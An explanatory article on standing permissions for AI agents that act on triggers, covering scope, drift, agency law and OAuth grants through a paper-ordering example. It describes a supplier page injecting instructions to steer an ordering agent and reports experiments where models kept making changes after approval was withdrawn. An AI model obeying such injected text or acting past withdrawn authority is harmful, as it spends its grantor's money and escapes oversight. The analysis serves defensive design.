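# Standing permissions for AI agents that act on triggers

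## What is a standing permission, and what does an AI agent do with one?

A standing permission is an authorization that stays in force after someone gives it, so its holder can act on it many times without asking again. For example, a tenant tells a bank to pay the rent every month, or an investor lets a broker trade within agreed limits. In software, a calendar app keeps its access to a user's account through OAuth, a widely used protocol for granting such access. An if-this-then-that rule switches on the porch light at sunset. A cryptocurrency owner lets a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) move coins out of the owner's wallet later.

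AI agents now hold such permissions too. An AI agent here means a program in which a language model decides which software tools to use and in what sequence, so it can send an email or place an order as well as write text. The major AI assistants can start an agent at a set time or when an event occurs, even if the user is away. The person or organization that gives the permission is the grantor, and the event or time at which the agent may use it is the trigger.

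### The parts of a standing permission

For example, an office might let an AI agent order 20 boxes of paper whenever the stock falls below 10. The permission lasts twelve months and limits the agent to three named suppliers and a maximum price of $45 a box.

| Part | What it settles | In the paper example |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Whose authority the agent uses | The office, through its manager |
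| Agent | Who may act | The office's ordering agent |
| Trigger | When the agent may act | Stock falls below 10 boxes |
| Allowed actions (the scope) | What the agent may do | Order 20 boxes of paper from any of three named suppliers |
| Limits on each action | How large one action may be | $45 a box, so $900 an order |
| Limits on the total | What all the actions together may come to | None |
| Period of validity | When the permission lapses by itself | After twelve months |
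| Conditions for asking again | When the agent must go back to the grantor | None |
| Means of revocation | How the grantor ends the permission early | None stated |

The office has filled six of the nine rows, and a manager could easily write this permission without noticing the other three. The missing limit on the total is the one that could cost the most. If the office uses five boxes a week, it will need 13 orders a year, for at most $11,700. The manager probably has that figure in mind, but the permission doesn't include it. Now suppose that delivery takes four days, and that the agent checks the shelf each morning and treats "falls below 10" as "is below 10". It can order on all four mornings without any single order breaking a limit, and the office then owes up to $3,600 for 80 boxes.

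### Grant time, action time and the cost of asking

The manager could instead have given a one-time approval, which covers a single order, or required approval of each action, in which case the agent prepares every order and waits for a yes. Phones offer this choice in menus with "once" and "always", and Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found the same menu in some of the 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents that they surveyed.

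A standing permission is distinguished by the gap between grant time, when the grantor gives the permission, and action time, when the agent does something under it. *Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (which standardizes internet protocols and has not endorsed the draft), calls these moments T0 and T1. One grant can lead to thousands of actions, and the grantor is by design absent from all of them. At action time the agent presents a valid credential, which shows that somebody authorized the agent in the past but not that the grantor agreed to this order, from this supplier at this price. Changes between the two moments, from paper prices to the agent's own software, can make the permitted orders differ from the ones the grantor wants, which is called "drift".

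Yossif argues that closing the gap by asking again each time defeats the purpose of delegating. A person can give real thought to a handful of actions, while an agent can carry out thousands, so requiring a human decision for every action hands the work back to the human. The argument depends on volume. It is strong for an agent that sorts mail or changes code all day, but a manager who approved each of thirteen paper orders a year would lose perhaps ten minutes.

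Some evidence also suggests that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that review can become habitual. The company's engineers had earlier described "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The 97% is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic cited it while explaining why it had replaced the prompts, and because, as Anthropic concedes, most of those prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands.

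Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports contrary evidence from an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions a model had flagged. A third group wrote four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

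People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions, while those who wrote rules blocked about 40%. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. The session took about eleven minutes, which is too short to show the fatigue of a month of prompts. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group late in recruitment without assigning them at random.

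The rules people wrote show how reluctant they are to decide in advance, even when given a form for doing so. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow", so by the definition above the participants gave just 10 standing permissions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under the "allow" rules, and participants approved the other 133 on the spot. The rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach prompts they saw, against 40% in the group that decided everything. Perhaps people who have just written rules trust whatever the rules let through to them. The study can't settle that, partly because the rule-writers saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask".

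*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes matching permissions to stakes. Routine tasks that matter little and are easy to undo can run on standing permissions. In health care or critical infrastructure, the agent would get access only when needed and only for the length of the task, with human approval where appropriate. However, the stakes of a standing permission are the combined stakes of everything it allows. One order of office paper is low-stakes, but the office has permitted repeated orders until the twelve months are up.

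### Limits that stop and limits that ask

An agent can ask for approval in some cases and not others, and Yossif distinguishes two kinds of limit that make this possible. A hard limit makes any action beyond it unauthorized. The agent may not order paper at $46 a box, however badly the office needs it. An escalation limit returns the decision to the grantor, who may well say yes. For example, the office could require the agent to ask before placing a third order in any calendar month. In normal use the agent would never need to ask, since five boxes a week means about one order a month. In the case of the four mornings, the agent would place two orders and ask the manager about the third, having spent $1,800 instead of $3,600.

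Setting such a limit takes judgment. Yossif notes that if it is too loose, the hard limits are the only real protection, and if it is too tight, the agent asks about everything again, which is roughly what Yan's participants faced with the 114 "ask" rules.

The principle of least privilege, from computer security, bears on how wide a standing permission should be. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. The agent that orders paper needs to read a stock count and order from three suppliers. It doesn't need the company credit card, and if it has the card, only its own compliance keeps it to those three suppliers.

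The second is the confused deputy, a program that holds legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone else's purpose. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about a compiler (a program that translates code) at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its home directory, and no way to specify which one it was using.

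An ordering agent can get into the same position. One of the three suppliers adds a line to its product page telling ordering agents that the cheap paper no longer exists and asking them to take the $45 paper. If the agent complies, it spends the office's money for the supplier's benefit while staying within every limit the office set. Yossif extends the term to any agent that uses a person's authority for actions the person never individually bounded. That covers nearly all delegation. Hardy's narrower sense is more useful because it requires the authority to serve somebody else's purpose.

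### A fixed rule and an agent that chooses

None of this is unique to language models. The office could have bought a simple reordering program that sends one supplier the same order for the same paper whenever the count drops below 10. A manager who has read that rule knows what every order will be. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) contrasts conventional applications, which run a fairly stable set of operations through predefined workflows, with AI agents, which can still be working when the conditions that justified their authority lapse.

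Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own agents, supports both kinds. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, the builder can attach an event either to a specific flow of actions or to an agent with instructions for working out the best response. In the second case, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the trigger registers the event and sends the agent a "payload", a message with information about the event and some instructions. The agent then chooses one or more actions based on that message.

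For the paper agent, the payload might be only "stock is 9", and the agent decides the rest. It may compare prices and buy plain paper at $28, or decide that glossy paper at $44 suits the office better. The permission covers both because it specifies only boxes of paper. This freedom is also the reason to use an agent, which can go to the next supplier on the list when the usual one has run out and the fixed rule fails. But the manager who grants this permission approves many possible orders, most of which they will never think of.

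It also matters whose authority the agent has when it chooses what to do. In its instructions for builders, Microsoft says that event triggers run on the credentials of the agent's author, and warns that other users of the agent might therefore reach data they have no right to see, which is the same problem Hardy described with his compiler. A preview from July 30, 2026 lets triggers run on the end user's credentials instead, according to a Microsoft notice that itelio reposted.

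### Scheduled and triggered runs in current assistants

Three leading assistants can start tasks without the user. In Claude Code, a scheduled task is a saved prompt together with code repositories and "connectors", which are stored links to outside services such as Slack. Anthropic's documentation, as of November 2026, lists three triggers: a schedule (at most once an hour), a web request that carries the task's secret token, and an event on the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, as of October, describes schedules that run at most once an hour for paying users, and tasks that start when a Gmail or Slack message arrives or when there is activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to code). Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, can also start tasks at a set time or in response to an event. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows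 in Gemini Apps* gives the example of a delayed flight, in which case Spark notifies the user and proposes a new itinerary.

The user usually sets these up, but connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update task that the user never asked for. The task runs until the user pauses or deletes it.

All three work through connections that the user made earlier, often for some other reason. A new Claude Code task includes every connector on the user's account by default, and the user has to remove the ones it doesn't need. Claude can read and write through them, and its actions appear under the user's name. ChatGPT tasks act through connected apps, within the permissions granted to each. Spark also draws on connected apps, and when it works in the user's own Chrome browser, it can reach every site where the user is signed in. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended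 the opposite default, no access until someone gives a reason for it. They argued that a mistake in such a system quickly shows up as a refusal, while a mistake in a system that allows access by default may go unnoticed. A connector that the user forgot to remove may go unnoticed in the same way.

Limits on what an agent can do in total mostly cap the number of runs. OpenAI caps a user's event-triggered tasks at 30 runs an hour and 720 a day. If each run placed one $900 paper order, that cap would allow $648,000 of orders in a day, so an office that wants a budget has to set its own.

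In all three products, a run can stop and wait for its user to answer. Anthropic treats the saved prompt as the agent's assignment but specifies that it "can't act as approval or consent" for actions during the run. In practice, a second model usually allows or blocks each action that would otherwise have needed the user's approval. The run halts for a human answer if the action matches a rule that requires asking, or after repeated blocks. In ChatGPT, an action that sends a message or changes outside data may need approval, and the task then pauses until the user reviews it. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's chat mode in May and June 2026, they found no way to give such approval in advance. By October, OpenAI was referring to "persistent permissions" that workspace administrators may control. Google designed Spark to seek confirmation before purchases, messages and changes to data,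 among other things.

Asking a question helps only if someone is there to answer it. Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks and warns that a user who is offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. The opposite failure, in which the agent waits for an answer and a needed action doesn't happen, is less dramatic and probably more common. For example, the paper agent reaches its escalation limit on a Friday evening and pauses, and the office runs out of paper before the manager opens the app on Monday.

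## How does a permission come to differ from what its grantor wants?

A standing permission fixes a set of allowed actions, P, when it is granted. For the paper agent, P contains every order of 20 boxes that the agent could place with the three suppliers, at up to $45 a box, while fewer than 10 boxes are left and the twelve months have not ended. The actions the manager wants form another set, I(t), which nobody writes down and which changes with t, the time of the action.

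A permission can allow an action its grantor doesn't want (in P but not in I(t)), such as ordering glossy paper at $44 when plain paper costs $28. It can also exclude an action the grantor does want (in I(t) but not in P), such as ordering paper at $46 during a shortage, when the office has run out and would gladly pay the extra dollar.

### Why a narrower permission only trades one error for the other

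If the manager lowers the price limit from $45 to $30, the agent can no longer place the glossy order, but it also can't order plain paper at $34 after a general price rise, which the manager would have wanted. Removing actions from P can block both unwanted and wanted orders, and it can't permit new ones. The cut does no harm only if the office will never want any of the removed orders before the permission lapses, which the manager has to judge when granting it.

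Whether to permit doubtful orders depends on how likely they are to be unwanted and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the chance that such an order is unwanted, L the loss if the agent places it anyway, and M the loss if the office wanted it and the agent couldn't place it. Permitting the order is better when qL is less than (1 − q)M. Suppose 90% of orders above $30 would be unwanted and would waste $320 each (20 boxes at $16 too much per box), while running out of paper costs the office $500. Permitting these orders costs $288 each on average and forbidding them costs $50, so the manager should lower the limit. With the same odds, a print shop that loses $5,000 when it runs out should leave the limit at $45.

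Better wording can sometimes reduce both errors. "Up to $30 a box, or up to $50 if no supplier has paper under $30" allows the shortage order and blocks the glossy one. But the grantor has to anticipate the shortage. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic model of who should control an agent's use of a user's account, treats many contingencies as hard to specify in advance because agents gain capabilities and platforms redesign their interfaces. Writing conditions also takes time. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found no study of what happens when a hurried grantor permits more than intended because a narrower permission takes more work to write.

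### Too broad from the start

Some of the unwanted actions in P were already unwanted on the day of the grant. When the paper agent orders on four mornings in a row, it does so because the manager never wanted a second order while the first was on its way but failed to exclude it. Nothing has drifted since the grant. A careful reader can find an overbroad permission like this on its first day, but can't tell then that a supplier will be sold in March.

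Services often make it hard to grant only the permission a task needs. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, gives the example of a user whose task implies a single transfer of $100 to Bob, while the service can only grant permission to use its transfer function. The agent's credential is then valid for every other transfer too.

An overly broad permission can go unnoticed because it hasn't yet caused harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off approval prompts for their coding agents, on machines whose credentials also gave access to the company's live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in live systems. The developers wanted both deletions, because they had just made the tables as temporary ones and meant to rebuild them. But nothing in the setup could have distinguished a temporary table from the customer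 records. The case comes from a security company's own reviews, with the details removed, and it can't show how common the problem is.

### Four sources of drift

The paper order can drift in at least four ways, and each can produce both errors.

| What changes | In the paper example | Permitted but unwanted | Wanted but not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | A supplier is sold to a company that delivers late | Orders from that supplier | Orders from the old owner's new shop |
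| The grantor's aims | The office moves to rooms that can store only 15 boxes | Orders of 20 boxes | Orders of 5 boxes |
| The agent | An update brings a new model and a new tool | Glossy paper at $44, which the old model never bought | Orders through a discount site that the new tool can reach |
| The permission's meaning | The supplier's "place orders" function comes to include subscriptions | A monthly subscription | Single orders, if the supplier moves them under a new label |

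When a supplier is sold or the office moves, the permission, P, stays the same while what the grantor wants, I(t), changes. The credential doesn't reflect this change because it records what the agent may do, but not why. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp call it "ghost execution" when valid credentials continue to authorize actions after their purpose has ended. Renewing the credential doesn't help because, as they point out, refreshing a token at 3 a.m. doesn't renew the mission that somebody set up at 9 a.m.

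A change in the agent is a stranger case, because the glossy order was permitted and unwanted all along, but the old model never placed it. The manager had been relying on the agent's habits as if they were a limit, and the update removed them. Testing the agent beforehand gives assurance only until the agent changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of an evaluation of version 17 of an agent's software. When the agent becomes version 18, the evaluation is still authentic and unexpired, but it no longer applies to the agent.

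When the meaning of a permission changes, its words stay the same but P changes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 vendor-published security advisories, all since fixed, for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. For example, one OpenClaw user's approval to run a named script still worked after its contents had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the software did something the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command in a different directory. Those twelve are failures to enforce P, and neither better wording nor more frequent renewal would have prevented them. The counts are weak evidence of which problem is more common, because the paper's selection rules left out several other kinds of failure.

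### The authorization-execution gap

*The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the difference between what a principal (the grantor) intends to authorize and what the agent executes. The paper follows a permission from the grantor's intention, through the words that convey it and the agent's reading of those words, to the agent's actions and any handoff to other agents. In the paper's example, Alice tells a travel agent to book an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250.

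The instruction leaves open whether $250 means the listed fare or the final charge, and what the agent should do if no such flight exists. The agent can also mistake content on the booking site, such as a banner recommending business class for $40 more, for a sign of what Alice prefers. And when several agents share the work, the combined result can exceed a limit even though each step looked acceptable to the agent that took it. For example, one agent picks an 8:00 flight, another picks an economy ticket at $235, and a booking service without access to Alice's budget adds $28 in taxes and seat fees, so she pays $263.

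The same visible failure can come from any of these sources, so Wu and colleagues want developers to diagnose the source before choosing a defense. They propose five checks during the run:

- whether the instruction leaves open questions that need an answer before the agent plans;
- whether each piece of content came from the grantor or from the environment;
- whether each proposed action is within scope;
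- whether stored information keeps a record of its origin;
- whether the pieces handed to another agent still respect all the limits together.

They argue that fixed workflows and human approval are valuable but can't guarantee that later steps stay within the original scope.

The diagnosis is useful, but it comes from a position paper without an experiment, and it fits standing permissions less well than it fits Alice's single booking. None of the three sources requires Alice to change her mind. The scope check compares each action with the agent's initial interpretation of the scope. An agent that orders paper could pass all five checks and keep sending 20 boxes to the old office, because the order matches what the manager meant in January. To catch drift, the check has to compare the action with a fresh estimate of I(t).

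A permission is always an estimate of what its grantor wants. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User (2026)* argues that an authorization decision includes a guess about the user's intent, which developers then call "verified" because the action followed the rules. Corrections the user makes afterward are a poor substitute for knowing that intent, since people judge a decision partly by how it turned out.

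### How agency law treats changed circumstances

The law of agency, which governs people acting on behalf of others, has a rule for when a permission no longer matches what its grantor wants. The main US statement of the rule is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow but don't have to.

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the act. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) prints in full, extends this to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them "when the agent determines how to act". Authority therefore depends on a reasonable estimate of I(t) at the time of action. The estimate must rest on what the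 principal said and did and on the circumstances of the appointment, so agents cannot substitute their own idea of what would be good for the principal.

Open Casebook discusses the case of Paul, who hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase contract. But the seller, who bullied Paul at school, has slipped in a clause that sends any claims about the bullying to arbitration, and Adam has no authority to agree to that. The paper agent could face the same problem with an order form that makes one supplier exclusive for five years. The manager's permission doesn't exclude such a clause, but no reasonable employee would think that authority to order 20 boxes included authority to accept it.

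Section 3.09 deals with the end of authority. It ends as the parties agreed, or when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". The test is what the agent *should* conclude, so an employee who ignores obvious news loses authority anyway. (Whether a supplier can still hold the office to the order is a separate question, which belongs with revocation.)

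In the paper order example, the rule works best when the office moves, because an agent that has read the new address should infer that nobody wants 20 boxes sent to the old one. The rule is less clear when a supplier is sold, because companies change hands all the time. The sale would probably end the agent's authority to buy there if the new owner were suing the office, but probably not if only the logo changed. The rule helps least when the agent itself changes, because a new model that tends to choose glossy paper would have to recognize its own tendency as the changed circumstance.

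The law also lets a grantor create a permission that outlasts their ability to change it. A power of attorney is a document that authorizes one person to act for another, for example to manage a bank account. Normally the authority ends if the grantor loses the mental capacity to act, although under section 3.08 it ends only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the grantor to lack capacity. A written document can instead keep the authority in force after the loss, which makes the power "durable", or have the authority begin at that point. The grantor decides in advance that P should govern when nobody can ask them about I(t).

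Software permissions stay in force by default when the grantor becomes incapacitated. A scheduled payment still runs the day after its owner has a stroke, though nobody chose that. Bucci and colleagues propose that systems check the grantor's condition each time the agent acts, using five states that range from normal to permanently incapacitated. If the grantor seemed impaired, the agent would hold new instructions and continue only with what the grantor had approved for that situation. The system would infer the state from signs such as presence and responsiveness, which requires watching people closely, and wrongly inferring impairment would stop a competent person from managing their own affairs. Bucci and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to decide.

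### Should an AI agent follow the same rule?

A machine or computer program cannot legally be an agent, according to Kleinberger's (2011) textbook on agency law, but developers could still build the rule into an AI agent. The argument for doing so is that the grantor is absent when the agent acts, and the agent may be the only one monitoring the situation. An agent that orders the paper just after reading the email about the move does something a sensible office assistant wouldn't. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want an agent to be able to recognize when a technically safe request is ambiguous enough in context to challenge it or ask a human.

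The objection to letting an agent act on its interpretation of the grantor's wishes is that a permission is supposed to bind the agent. If that interpretation determines what the agent may do, the agent can decide the extent of its own authority, and so can anyone who can influence what it reads.

The objection is right about section 2.02, whose "necessary or incidental" acts can take an agent beyond the listed actions. An AI agent that reasoned this way might convince itself that it may use the company credit card. But section 3.09, the other half of the law's rule, only ends authority. An agent can adopt that section alone and act only when an action is in both P and its own estimate of I(t). Even if its estimate is bad, it never places an order outside P. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized? (2026)* proposes a limit of this kind, with a fixed ceiling that nothing observed during the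 agent's session can raise and beneath which active authority may shrink freely. The drawback is that the agent still can't take actions the grantor wants if they are outside P. After the move, for example, the agent could stop ordering 20 boxes but couldn't order five.

The agent still has some discretion, because refusing to buy from two of the three suppliers amounts to choosing the third. A rival could plant a false report that a supplier has closed and so steer the order without breaking any limit. A human agent who misjudges such things may have to answer for it in court, but software won't. It therefore seems better for the agent to pause and ask the grantor than to treat the permission as over, at least where a delay would do little harm. How often it would pause wrongly or fail to pause would have to be tested.

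### Do language models notice that an instruction is out of date?

Santos-Grueiro tested this most directly, with five models on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to records in online services. The instructions allowed a change only while the owner's approval, and the conditions under which the owner gave it, still held. After the agent began, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Depending on the condition, the agent got no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. Each model faced 36 such changes in each condition. The table gives the number of tasks completed without authority. Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter blocked some runs.

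| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Many of the failures without a signal were unavoidable because the agent could not see that approval had been withdrawn. But ordinary reading tools could have revealed 14 of the changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those cases and Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet 5.5 checked it in 12 and improved less. Standard tests can miss these failures. On three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, four of the models made every change after the owner had revoked permission,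 and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) describes the opposite error, in which an agent obeys a ban that no longer exists. In one scenario, an agent inherits six short notes, one of which rules out a cheap vendor because of unreliable delivery. Two later quarters of delivery data have lifted the ban, but the agent may look up the records behind only two of the notes before it decides. Across six models and 150 runs, 76% of the decisions followed the old ban. When Nakayashiki made sure that the vendor's record was one of the two, 146 of 150 decisions followed the new data. The models could use the correction but rarely looked it up, perhaps because a firm prohibition seems settled.

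Showing the date of the latest record beside each note didn't clearly help. In a related test, it helped to add one sentence telling the agent to prefer checking notes that state a limit on something it is considering. Giving agents four lookups instead of two also helped, raising the share of runs in which they checked the outdated constraint from 17% to 88.7%. Nakayashiki built these situations for the experiment, so the results don't measure how often real agents inherit outdated rules.

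In both experiments a record or a notice stated the change outright, but often nobody states it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios for *STALE* in which later news undermines an earlier statement without contradicting it, as when a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of the questions right. When the news concerned the same fact as the old statement, it recognized the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but only 30% of the time if the question presupposed the old situation. Stronger models have appeared since, but the 30% is the worrying figure for standing permissions, because a saved prompt presupposes the old situation every time it runs. For example, "Restock the paper at Elm Street" presupposes that the office is still at Elm Street.

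The form of an instruction may add to the problem. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents (2026)* discusses the files where programmers leave standing instructions for coding agents. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" describes the code as it was when someone wrote the line, but is worded as a command. When the code changes, the description becomes false, but the command is worded as firmly as before. Similarly, a list of three approved suppliers records what the manager thought of them when granting the permission.

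Agents sometimes notice a change by themselves. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents (2026)* describes a single illustrative case, in which GPT-5.5 was given a series of filing tasks and the correct folder changed without notice. Two tasks later, the agent rechecked, corrected the folder and kept the five other details that were still right. It then used the corrected version for five more deliveries.

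The reminder's position seems to matter a great deal. *Experience Rot (2026)* tested agents whose earlier experience of a service had gone out of date. A notice that the service had changed, with a pointer to the documentation, raised success only to 50%. Notices worked far better for the leading models in Santos-Grueiro's study, probably because they included the relevant fact rather than only a pointer to it. With an instruction in the system prompt (the standing text that precedes every task) to check the documentation before writing, success was only 29%. The agents followed that instruction 98% of the time in an earlier task but 4% of the time in the later test task. When the same instruction was at the end of the task message, every agent checked, and success rose to 99%.

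The instruction "check the supplier list and the delivery address" therefore belongs in the message that each trigger sends to the paper agent, rather than in the instructions the manager wrote when granting the permission. In *Experience Rot*, the extra checking increased the text the agents had to read by 40%, even when nothing had changed. It also depends on someone keeping the list up to date. When the documentation lacked the answer, every agent searched it as told, but success stayed at 25%.

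## What can an OAuth grant express, and what does it leave out?

The office's agent needs a credential that the suppliers' ordering systems will accept, and OAuth 2.0 is the usual way to get one. OAuth lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the core specification in 2012 as RFC 6749. How much of the manager's permission reaches a supplier depends on what the grant can express.

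### From the consent screen to an order eleven months later

Suppose one of the three suppliers, Northside Paper, supports OAuth. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. The agent sends the manager's browser to Northside's authorization server, which issues credentials. The request identifies the agent's software and includes a scope, such as `orders.write`.
2. The server has the manager sign in and shows a consent screen: "Allow Office Agent to place orders on your account?" The manager clicks "Allow".
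3. The server sends the browser back to the agent with an authorization code, which works once and expires within minutes.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, the credential it will present with each request. Someone could have stolen the code on its way through the browser, so the agent should also prove that it is the program that started the procedure.
5. The agent sends an order together with the access token. Northside's ordering service checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and has the right scope.
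6. When the access token expires, the agent presents a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it received in step 4. The server issues a new access token.

The manager takes part only in step 2. The agent can repeat steps 5 and 6 for as long as the refresh token works, including at night and during the manager's holidays. If access tokens last five minutes and the agent fetches one for each of its 13 orders, it holds a usable access token for 65 minutes of the year. For the rest of the year, the standing permission consists of the refresh token and the server's record of the grant. Short-lived access tokens limit what a thief can do with a stolen one, but they don't shorten the standing permission.

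RFC 6749 lets the server decide how long a refresh token lasts. The manager wanted the permission to lapse after twelve months, but the grant cannot include that limit unless Northside offers a setting for it.

### What a scope contains

A scope is a short text label whose meaning the service defines. Northside's `orders.write` would probably cover any order that the account can place. The agent could use the same token to order 20 boxes at $28 each ($560) or 2,000 boxes at $45 each ($90,000). The token enforces only one of the limits in the manager's permission, the choice of supplier, because it works only at Northside. The other limits remain in the agent's instructions and hold only if the agent follows them.

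Northside could define finer labels, such as one for paper orders under $1,000, but covering 200 products in ten price bands would take 2,000 labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, call this "scope explosion". In their example, the owner of a home with hundreds of connected devices would face a list of thousands of scopes, which consent screens were not designed to handle.

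Consent screens have often made the user accept every scope an application requested or none. In 2026, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began letting an application's developer mark some scopes as optional. The user can remove those before approving, and the access token then contains only the scopes that remain. The main example Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez give in *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* is software that gives agents access to tools and may request every permission an agent could conceivably use.

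With optional scopes, the manager could let the agent place orders but refuse it access to the saved payment cards, provided the agent's developer has marked card access as optional. A developer has good reason to require the scopes the agent can't work without, but this lets the developer decide what the manager may withhold. The screen still grants everything by default, so a manager who clicks through it, as Claude Code's users seem to have done with permission prompts, grants as much access as before. And `orders.write` is still either on or off, so the manager can't attach a numerical limit to it.

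Letting users decline some permissions isn't new. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline*, from September 2026, notes that GitHub already lets users grant less than an application requests and that Google shows checkboxes for many permissions. RFC 6749 has always allowed a server to issue a narrower token than the application asked for. For agents, InfoQ suggests requiring read access, making write access optional, and having the agent stop when it lacks a permission instead of improvising.

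### Writing the limits into the grant

Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in May 2023, add a structured format for permissions. The application sends a list of entries called authorization details. Each entry has a type and the fields that belong to that type. The paper order could look like this:

```
[
  {
    "type": "supplies_order",
    "actions": ["place_order"],
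    "product": "office paper",
    "boxes_per_order": 20,
    "max_price_per_box": { "amount": "45.00", "currency": "USD" },
    "valid_until": "2027-12-31"
  }
]
```

If the access token contains this entry, Northside's ordering service can check every order against it and refuse one for 2,000 boxes or one with a price of $46. The limits then hold even if the agent misreads its instructions or an attacker takes control of it.

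But RFC 9396 supplies only the format. Northside would have to invent the type `supplies_order`, document its fields and write the code that checks them. The other two suppliers might define different fields, or none. There is no central registry of types, as McGuinness (2026) notes in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*. The table compares the two formats on the parts of the manager's permission where the choice between them matters or where neither helps much.

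| Part of the permission | With a scope | With authorization details |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Not expressed | No common field |
| Allowed actions | Place any order | Order 20 boxes of paper |
| Limits on each action | None | $45 a box |
| Limits on the total | None | Possible, if the supplier defines a field and keeps count |
| Period of validity | However long the server lets refresh tokens work | An end date, if the supplier defines the field |
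| Conditions for asking again | None | No common field |

Chen and colleagues see fixed values as the main weakness of authorization details. An agent planning a picnic may not know what a park shelter costs until it has done several other steps, so it can't ask at the start for permission to pay that exact amount. The objection is weaker when the grant sets a ceiling. The manager doesn't know next October's paper price either, but "up to $45" covers it. Authorization details are more limited when nobody can predict what kind of action the task will need. If an agent discovers in October that it needs to rent storage space, its grant has no entry for that, whatever the ceiling.

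### Conditions, totals and reasons

The gap analysis by Chen and colleagues uses scenarios, not measurements. Readers can check its claims about what the standards lack against the standards themselves, but its claims about how users react to consent screens are plausible conjecture.

One of their scenarios is a standing permission with a trigger. Bob sets up a routine in which, at 7 a.m. on weekdays, his home hub turns on the bedroom lights, sets the thermostat to 70°F and starts the coffee maker. A refresh token suits this well because Bob consents once and the routine can keep running. But OAuth has no standard way to limit the permission to 7 a.m. on weekdays. The hub's developer or the device maker has to write that check, and each may write it differently. Without the check, the token can be used to start the coffee maker at any time.

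The paper agent's trigger is harder to enforce. Northside could add a field for "only when stock is below 10", but it can't check the office's stock itself. It would have to rely on the agent's count or get one from a source it trusts more.

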